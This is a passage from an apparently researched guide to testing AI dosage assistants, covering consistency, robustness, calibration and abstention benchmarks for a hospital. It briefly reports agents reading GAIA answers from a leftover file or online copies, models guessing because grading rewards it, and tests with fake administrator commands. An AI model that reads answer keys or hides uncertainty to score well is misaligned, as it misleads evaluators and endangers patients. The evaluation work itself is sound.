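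The small database lacked many articles that courts seldom cite. Ovcharov estimates its coverage with a formula like the one for failure-free cases. If a database holds a random share p of all citation records, an article that courts have cited k times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The small database held about 0.14% of the large one's records, so an article with 2,000 citations had a 94% chance of appearing in it, but one with 100 citations had only a 13% chance. Models that cited articles that courts cite less often therefore looked less honest.

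Ovcharov also took 54 citations from a fifth system that the small database had rejected and checked them against a separate register of legislation. All 54 were real articles. The large database rejected only four citations across all the systems. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a housing code that ends at Article 193. One was a real article that no court in the database had cited. The fourth may have been a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not tell.

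Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with the small version of the database and Amazon Nova Pro with the large one, but with only 100 questions, no difference between any two of the four models was statistically significant. A larger test might show a significant difference, but it would still measure only whether an article exists, not whether it supports the answer.

Ovcharov excluded the fifth system from the comparison. It is a legal assistant that searches court decisions before answering, and its documents came from the same source as the database. The dosage assistant has the same problem. If it answers from the hospital's drug list and the pharmacists mark it against that list, a misprinted dose will count as correct. For the most dangerous drugs, the pharmacists should check the answer key against an independent source, such as the manufacturer's information.

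The pharmacists should also store a dated copy of the key with each set of results. Ovcharov could not rerun the original test because a routine update had overwritten the small database.

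## Does the system give the same result when a request is repeated or reworded?

An AI dosage assistant may answer a question correctly for one nurse and wrongly for the next, even if both type the same words. Testers can't detect this if they ask each question only once. They have to repeat requests to measure consistency and reword them to measure robustness.

### Why identical requests get different answers

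Some of the variation is deliberate. The system usually picks each word at random, with more likely words picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the most likely word, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

In practice, repeating a request does not reliably give the same result. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, and results still differed from run to run. They attribute this to the way servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

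A supplier's server handles many customers' requests at once, and the order in which it adds numbers depends partly on how busy it is. Changing the order can slightly change the results, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely words ranks higher. The system adds the higher-ranked word to the text and computes the rest of the answer from there, so the rest can differ too.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, generally don't let users set the temperature. Agents' results also vary because the web pages and tools they use may respond differently each time.

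### Counting repeated successes

Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The stricter measure is pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a single attempt, both equal ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Suppose two assistants each succeed 90% of the time on average. The first is erratic and has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the second is steady and always succeeds on the same nine tasks in every ten and always fails on the other.

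| | Erratic assistant | Steady assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The erratic assistant scores almost 100% on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, but all eight attempts succeed on only 43% of tasks (0.9^8). A hospital can choose k, the number of attempts, to match its own use. If eight nurses a week ask how much paracetamol an adult can have, pass^8 is the chance that all eight get the right answer.

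Rabanser and colleagues use the measure in the last row, outcome consistency. For each task, testers calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The erratic assistant scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on every task. The steady assistant scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 on each of the nine tasks it completes and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1 on the one it fails.

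A high score doesn't show that a system is good, because one that always fails gets a perfect score. The measure also records only success or failure, so three different wrong doses in three runs count as perfectly consistent. It also overstates consistency when there are few runs. With five runs per task, the erratic assistant would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because 59% of its tasks would have no failures by chance.

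Testers can estimate pass@k and pass^k more accurately by running each task more than k times. Suppose a system gets five of six runs right. Any four of those runs include at least one success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100%. Four runs picked at random are all successes a third of the time, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Rabanser and colleagues score each of their twelve metrics from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

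| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay stable |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
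| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual results, combining calibration and discrimination |
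| Safety (bounded severity) | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety (bounded severity) | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

They applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys.

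Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. For example, a question about the census in France became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" To test how the agents handled faults, the researchers' software disrupted 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar problems. To test how they handled changes in the environment, it renamed data fields and rewrote times such as 14:00 as 2:00 PM.

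### What the 15 models did

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structured tasks in τ-bench make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended web tasks offer more ways to go wrong.

Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, particularly on GAIA.

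Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. A simpler, partial explanation may be that repeated failure also counts as consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker gets only 16.7% of tasks right, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest, presumably because it fails most tasks every time.

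Tool faults and changed formats had little effect on most models. Rewording requests had a larger effect, and prompt robustness scores on the tracker ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. A score of 0.76 means that an agent loses about a quarter of its accuracy when users phrase their requests differently. Some of that loss could come from the test itself if a paraphrase changed the meaning of a request, as some of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' rewritten messages did.

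The fault test also exposes agents to few lasting errors. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the test software retries a disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so a lasting error reaches the agent on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no lasting error in about 80% of its tasks. The high scores therefore don't show that an agent could cope with a prolonged tool outage.

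Rewording a task can change how an agent approaches it as well as whether it succeeds. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that minor changes to tasks in three agent benchmarks could make an agent's whole strategy break down, even when it had the knowledge to complete the task. Measures of the steps the agent took revealed these problems much better than its success rate on a single attempt.

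**Predictability.** Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rates more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues score as 1 minus risk. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99% of tasks and causes the most severe grade of harm on the other 1% would score 0.99 on safety. Including that score in the average would raise the agent's overall score and hide the rare disasters.

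Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of agent software. Their choice of metrics was also partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more reliable than they would be at the higher temperatures that some tasks need for the best accuracy.

In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it has no results for GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. It also records two corrections. An early version of the paper gave a task an outcome consistency of 0 unless all five runs had the same outcome, so those scores can't be compared with the current ones. The researchers also found that agents could get the GAIA answers from a file the test software had left accessible or from copies online.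 A hospital that gives an agent access to its files during testing should store the answer key elsewhere.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

As long as models make mistakes, accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a model's failures are predictable or whether it will still do well when users reword their questions. Rabanser and colleagues agree that more capable models would solve this problem if they reached 100% accuracy, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they consider this irrelevant in practice. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

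The reply is right, but capability and reliability are more closely related than it implies. If a system's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)², which is 0 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. On the tracker, the four most accurate agents, which get 75% to 80% of tasks right, are also the top four for overall reliability and for outcome consistency.

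Yet even a small error rate makes a failure likely over many requests. If an assistant has a 99% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, it has a 92% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, but only a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. A hospital that handles thousands of questions a month would see about 10 failures per 1,000 questions.

### Easy questions, every time

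Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 that tests models on easy questions, where accuracy is already high. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order, layout or similar details. One question shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those with no steam rising from them.

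The researchers wrote each original question to test one simple skill. They kept it only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted it with no more than pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and at least three had to answer correctly. The median solving time was about a minute for most kinds of question.

Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models every question six times, without giving them tools. Their main score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 attempts in total. The table shows eight of the models, each at its highest tested reasoning effort.

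| Model | One attempt | All four attempts at a question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
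| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

All 18 models almost always got at least one of the 16 attempts right, with scores between 98.5% and 100%. A company that allowed retries and counted any success would therefore see little difference between the best and worst models.

GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the steady assistant. It got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so nearly all its errors fell on the same few questions. If its errors had been spread at random over all attempts, it would have passed only 0.978^16 = 70% of the families. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much more erratic. It got at least one of four attempts right on 83.6% of questions, but all four right on only 52.6%. Across all the models, about half of the lost marks came from questions a model always failed and about half from questions it sometimes got right.

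These results partly support the view that greater capability makes models more reliable. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Fable's single-attempt accuracy rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, and its whole-family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7%. But whole-family scores were still well below single-attempt accuracy. The benchmark also contains no tasks that involve tools or multiple steps, the kind on which Rabanser and colleagues found the least progress.

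Success on one version of a question did not reliably predict success on the others. Among the top 12 models, most question families with any errors had them on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced errors in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11.

Testers can therefore learn more from variants than the previous section's example suggested. That example assumed a correlation of 0.5 between questions about the same drug, which made 300 questions worth only about 55 independent ones. In Kelly and colleagues' families, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models. At 0.20, the same 300 questions would be worth about 107 independent ones. But Kelly and colleagues' variants sometimes changed the correct answer, so they differed more than pure rewordings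 would. A hospital should measure the correlation in its own results before relying on a figure as low as 0.20.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%, which is a better guide for a dosage assistant that handles only typed questions. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. A hospital's dosage assistant would make a similar mistake if it gave the standard adult dose when the nurse had mentioned that the patient was a child.

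Letting a model reason for longer helped far more with text than with images. Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, but its score on visual tasks rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Since suppliers often charge more for longer reasoning, a hospital may test an assistant at high effort and then deploy it at low effort, in which case the test would overstate its reliability.

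Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday requests. The 92.4% also has no human equivalent, because people attempted only the original questions, once each. They got 90.8% of the retained ones right. Most people might well score below GPT-6.2 Astra if they had to answer correctly all 16 times.

### How much change a model can tolerate

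A robustness test can also make gradually larger changes to find where performance breaks down. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, the August 2026 study of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, tested seven families of change, each at five levels. Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the candidate tests. These checks were meant to ensure that the original answer was still correct or, in the family of unanswerable questions, that no answer existed.

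The study defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. For o4-mini, which got 98% of the originals right, the threshold is 0.8 × 98% = 78.4%.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
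| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Padding with related detail | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

GPT-4o mini handled typing errors, but its performance dropped sharply at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4-mini showed the opposite pattern. A single robustness score would hide these differences. A hospital using a model like GPT-4o mini would want to test messages in which nurses mention a patient's visitors or lunch along with the drug.

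The levels for unanswerable questions are types of question, not degrees of difficulty. At level 1, the problem leaves out essential information, and the models identified this 92% to 95% of the time. At level 5, the problem rests on an impossible premise. Phi-4-mini identified this 47% of the time, even though it was the weakest model on the original problems, while the other three did so only 7% to 8% of the time.

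Conflicting instructions ranged from mild suggestions to fake commands from an administrator. Obeying them may not always be a failure of robustness, since a user who adds an instruction may want the system to follow it. The right behaviour is clearer for a dosage assistant, because nothing in a nurse's message should make it ignore the drug list.

None of the four models collapsed under paraphrasing, but several agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA did much worse after a rewording. The type of task may explain the difference. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, and any sensible reading leads to the same calculation. On an open-ended task, an agent that reads the request slightly differently may search for something else, and later steps then build on that search. A hospital should not assume that an assistant that handles reworded short questions will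 also handle reworded requests to search through records.

The study covers only one subject and four older models. Language models did much of the checking and marked the answers to unanswerable questions, and the study did not compare a sample of their judgments with human ones. It is therefore more useful as a method that a hospital could copy than as a guide to the collapse points of current systems.

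### Answers that change from day to day

Repeating a question five times in an afternoon doesn't show whether the answer will be the same next week. The supplier may update the model, or a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

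Full Fact found that chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and that none repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive topics, including voter ID and asylum support. It found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other weaknesses were more common. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

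The study's 22 questions are too few to measure the rate of day-to-day change precisely, but the results suggest that answers should stay the same only while the facts do. If a benefit rate changes on Monday, a chatbot that repeats Sunday's answer is consistent but wrong. If the hospital reruns its fixed set of questions every day, it should compare the answers with the current drug list, not with the previous day's answers. Each revision of the list should change only some of the answers.

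### When variation is harmless or useful

Two answers can differ in wording and still give the same dose, interval and warnings. A word-for-word comparison would count them as inconsistent, so pharmacists should compare only the details that affect treatment. Variation in an agent's steps may not matter either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always follows the same path is easier to audit but may adapt less well to obstacles, so they suggest leaving the trajectory metrics out of the score where flexibility is valuable.

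For brainstorming and other creative work, a higher temperature produces more varied ideas, and the user can ignore the bad ones. Variation is also useful when a reliable check exists. A programmer who can run tests on code, or a mathematician who can put a proof through a proof checker, needs only one of several attempts to succeed. Pass@k is the right measure here. With a 90% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time. The dosage assistant has no equivalent check, because a nurse who had to look up the dose to choose between three answers would save no time by using the assistant.

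Even without a check, repeated runs can remove some random errors. If the erratic assistant answers each question three times and the system returns the majority answer, the result is right at least 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The steady assistant stays at 90% because it makes the same mistake each time. An organisation that can run each question three times might therefore prefer the erratic assistant, unless it can identify the steady assistant's failures in advance and send those questions to a person.

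## Does the system know when it is likely to be wrong?

An organisation can send a system's wrong answers to a person only if it can identify them before anyone acts on them. A list of questions the system got wrong in testing helps, but nurses will also ask new ones. For those, a hospital needs a confidence score, an estimate of the chance that a particular answer is right.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

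Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Kalai and colleagues cite a definition from weather forecasting by the statistician A. P. Dawid: a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A system can have one without the other. In the table, three invented dosage assistants answer the same ten questions. Each gets eight right and two wrong, but they report different levels of confidence.

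| Questions | Result | Graded assistant | Flat assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | 100% | 80% | 99% |
| 7 and 8 | Right | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Average confidence | 80% right | 80% | 80% | 98.2% |
| Discrimination | | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

An assistant's confidence scores can be calibrated and still not help a pharmacist decide which answers to check. Suppose two assistants each answer ten questions and get two wrong. The flat assistant reports 80% confidence in every answer, which is perfectly calibrated because it is right eight times out of ten. But a pharmacist with time to check four answers would have to choose them at random, and would catch 0.8 of the two errors on average. The graded assistant is also calibrated, because it is right on all six answers it scores at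 100% and on half of the four it scores at 50%. A pharmacist who checks those four catches both errors.

The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The graded assistant's eight right and two wrong answers form 16 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 4, so the score is (12 + 2) / 16 = 0.88.

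The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues reverse the scale in their metrics. For the flat assistant, the score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16.

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so it can rank systems in an unhelpful order. The overconfident assistant has the worst score of the three, yet a pharmacist who checked every answer below 97% would catch both errors with two checks. The hospital could also correct this assistant's confidence scores by looking up how often past answers at each level were right. No correction would make the flat assistant's scores useful, because they contain no information about individual questions. It is therefore worrying that the newer agents in Rabanser and colleagues' web tests had improved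 in calibration but not in discrimination.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess when unsure partly because the usual grading rewards it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore has a higher average score than "I don't know" even when its chance of being right is only 1 in 365, as with a stranger's birthday.

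Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Connecting the model to documents does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing.

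The arithmetic is indisputable, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker. It doesn't establish how much of a real model's guessing comes from developers pursuing benchmark scores, which is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a result showing that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after it had learned from text, but less closely after reinforcement learning. This fits their argument, but reinforcement learning changes a model in many ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of grading.

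### Making wrong answers cost something

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. Answering therefore pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

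The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 80% confident has an expected score of −1 if it answers (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% confident has an expected score of 0.5.

Some human exams, including India's entrance tests for engineering colleges, deduct marks in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream AI benchmarks to do the same, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if all the prominent benchmarks still reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold. A model that is given the threshold could adjust when it answers and score best at every threshold. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often will score best at some thresholds and one that guesses often will score best at others.

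Kalai and colleagues concede that the scheme is crude. It treats a tenfold overdose and a trivial slip as the same error, and it doesn't account for answers that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask a question back. They would prefer to set penalties by real harm but consider this impractical for a general benchmark, whose users face different harms. A hospital can set penalties this way because it has only one use to consider and has already graded the severity of each kind of error.

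### Do models apply a threshold?

A stated threshold helps only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right and acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found signs of both in GPT-4o. The study measured confidence using the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers, rescaled to match its accuracy. When answers were grouped by confidence, the correlation between confidence and error rate was −0.97. Confidence was also the best predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain when it had the option.

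The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because grouping averages away the differences between individual answers, and a hospital needs to judge answers one at a time. Without instructions about how confident it should be before answering, GPT-4o used a threshold of about 77% confidence, at which it abstained half the time. That threshold would be too low for most questions about drug doses.

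*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests whether open-weight models will change their threshold for answering on request. A model may say "I don't know" more often when the prompt mentions a penalty but still not switch from answering to declining at the right confidence level. The study therefore states the same rule in several ways. One version deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, while another deducts nothing but awards 0.75 points for "I don't know". Both make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so a model that follows the rule should decline the same questions in each version.

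In another condition, the prompt supplies a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, and the model only has to decide whether to give that answer. Failure here comes from misapplying the rule rather than from poor self-knowledge, because the model doesn't have to estimate the probability itself.

A hospital could use this design by running its test questions with stated confidence thresholds of 50%, 90% and 99%. The assistant should answer fewer questions as the threshold rises, and at least 90% of the answers it gives at the 90% threshold should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check it without asking the model to put a number on its confidence.

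### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and scores an abstention as 0. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

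The current version has 3,000 private questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model is asked every question once, without tools, so the results show what it can recall and when it declines to answer. A dosage assistant that consults a drug list could do much better.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At maximum reasoning effort, it gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the other 9%.

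Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, this is 12 / 21, or roughly 57%, though rounding in the published figures could shift it by about six points either way. So when the model lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than not.

About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are false (12 / 91). The 57% hallucination rate is easily mistaken for that share. The rate also depends on accuracy. A model that got only 40% right and the same 12% wrong would have a rate of 12 / 60 = 20%, although its users would see just as many false answers and far fewer true ones.

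Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rate on the page, 4%. Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort, so an organisation should measure abstention at the effort setting it will use. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model knows the answers, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

The table shows the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. All figures except Fable 5.2's come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) or are calculated from its published scores and rates.

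| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Errors among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Opus 5.5 does worse than Fable 5.2 on every measure, but the choice between Fable 5.2 and Argon depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Argon 46. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 and Argon about +29. An assistant that never answered would score 0, so at that penalty an organisation would be better off not using Fable 5.2 than using its answers unchecked. The two systems score the same at a penalty of about 3. Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty,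 which is Kalai and colleagues' reason for stating it.

A model that answers more questions correctly is not necessarily better at declining the ones it would get wrong. On the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But among the questions it did not get right, the share it tried to answer rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two changes cancelled out, so its net score stayed the same.

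Developers seem able to change this behaviour. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but new questions alone are unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%.

A mainstream ranking now also includes part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal. In the October 2026 version of its general Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. Other parts of the index still give no credit for abstaining.

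### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any product and costs almost nothing, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which models were often overconfident and different ways of asking helped inconsistently. It also cites other research that found further training can teach a model to express useful probabilities in words.

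A tester can also use the probabilities from which the system picks each word, but suppliers restrict access to them. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, could obtain probabilities for only the 20 most likely options at each step from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none from Claude models. Word probabilities can also make a model seem unsure of a dose when the probability is only split between "1 g" and "1,000 mg", which are the same amount.

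Repeated sampling avoids the need for access. The tester asks the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and takes the share that agree as the confidence score. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "1 g" and "1,000 mg" count as one. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

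Higher entropy means more uncertainty. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of eight, one and one gives 0.92, and an even split between two doses gives 1. The method usually needs five to ten answers to each question, which multiplies the computation required.

Neither form of repeated sampling can detect an error that the model makes every time. Thoria and colleagues call this committed failure, in which a model settles early on a wrong line of reasoning and repeats it in every sample. The problem may grow as models improve. In Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were on questions it got wrong in all four attempts. If it gave the same wrong answer to such a question each time, checking whether the attempts agreed would have flagged less than a fifth of the questions it got wrong.

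Thoria and colleagues measured how uncertain a model was at each word of its reasoning within a single answer, then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the first 128 words or word pieces, the first 256, and so on. In committed failures, an early stretch predicted the error better than the whole text did. In other cases, uncertainty built up throughout, and the whole text was the better predictor. Their predictions about these two patterns held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test.

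The method needs a moderate failure rate, because a classifier cannot learn much from a handful of errors. Thoria and colleagues also tried questions from a law school admissions test, but every model's results fell outside the range where the method applies. A dosage assistant that fails on 3% of questions might well fall outside it too.

A trained probe uses the model's internal state, instead of its words, to judge whether an answer is likely to be right. Developers record the numbers inside the network while it answers questions with known results, then train a small classifier to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Tsiokos used the same technique to study what small networks had learned about addition. Thoria and colleagues cite research in which probes could identify a model's final answer well before the model wrote it. A probe needs only one run of the model per question,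 but it requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that rents a closed model would depend on the supplier to build one.

### Choosing a threshold

Once it has a confidence score, the hospital has to decide how low the score can be before the assistant should refer the question to a pharmacist. Suppose that a referral costs c points of harm and a wrong answer costs s points. Answering is better when the expected harm, (1 − p) × s, is below c, which means

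p > 1 − c/s

On the severity scale in the hospital's test plan, a needless referral scores 1 point. The threshold is therefore 90% for questions where an error would score 10 points and 99% for questions where it would score 100.

This rule requires calibrated scores. If the scores are not calibrated, the hospital can sort its marked test answers by confidence and compare the results of several cut-offs. The figures below are for an invented example of 1,000 questions, 32 of which the assistant would get wrong if it answered them all. In the example, pharmacists handle every referral correctly.

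| Rule | Answered | Wrong | Referred | Harm at 10 points per error | Harm at 100 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 32 | 0 | 320 | 3,200 |
| Answer at 90% or more | 900 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Answer at 99% or more | 600 | 2 | 400 | 420 | 600 |

If each error counts for 10 points, the strictest rule does more harm than no rule, because it wastes so much time on referrals, but it is the best of the three if each error counts for 100. The hospital could not draw up such a table for an assistant that gave every answer the same confidence, since any cut-off would either release every answer or refer every question.

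### What conformal prediction guarantees

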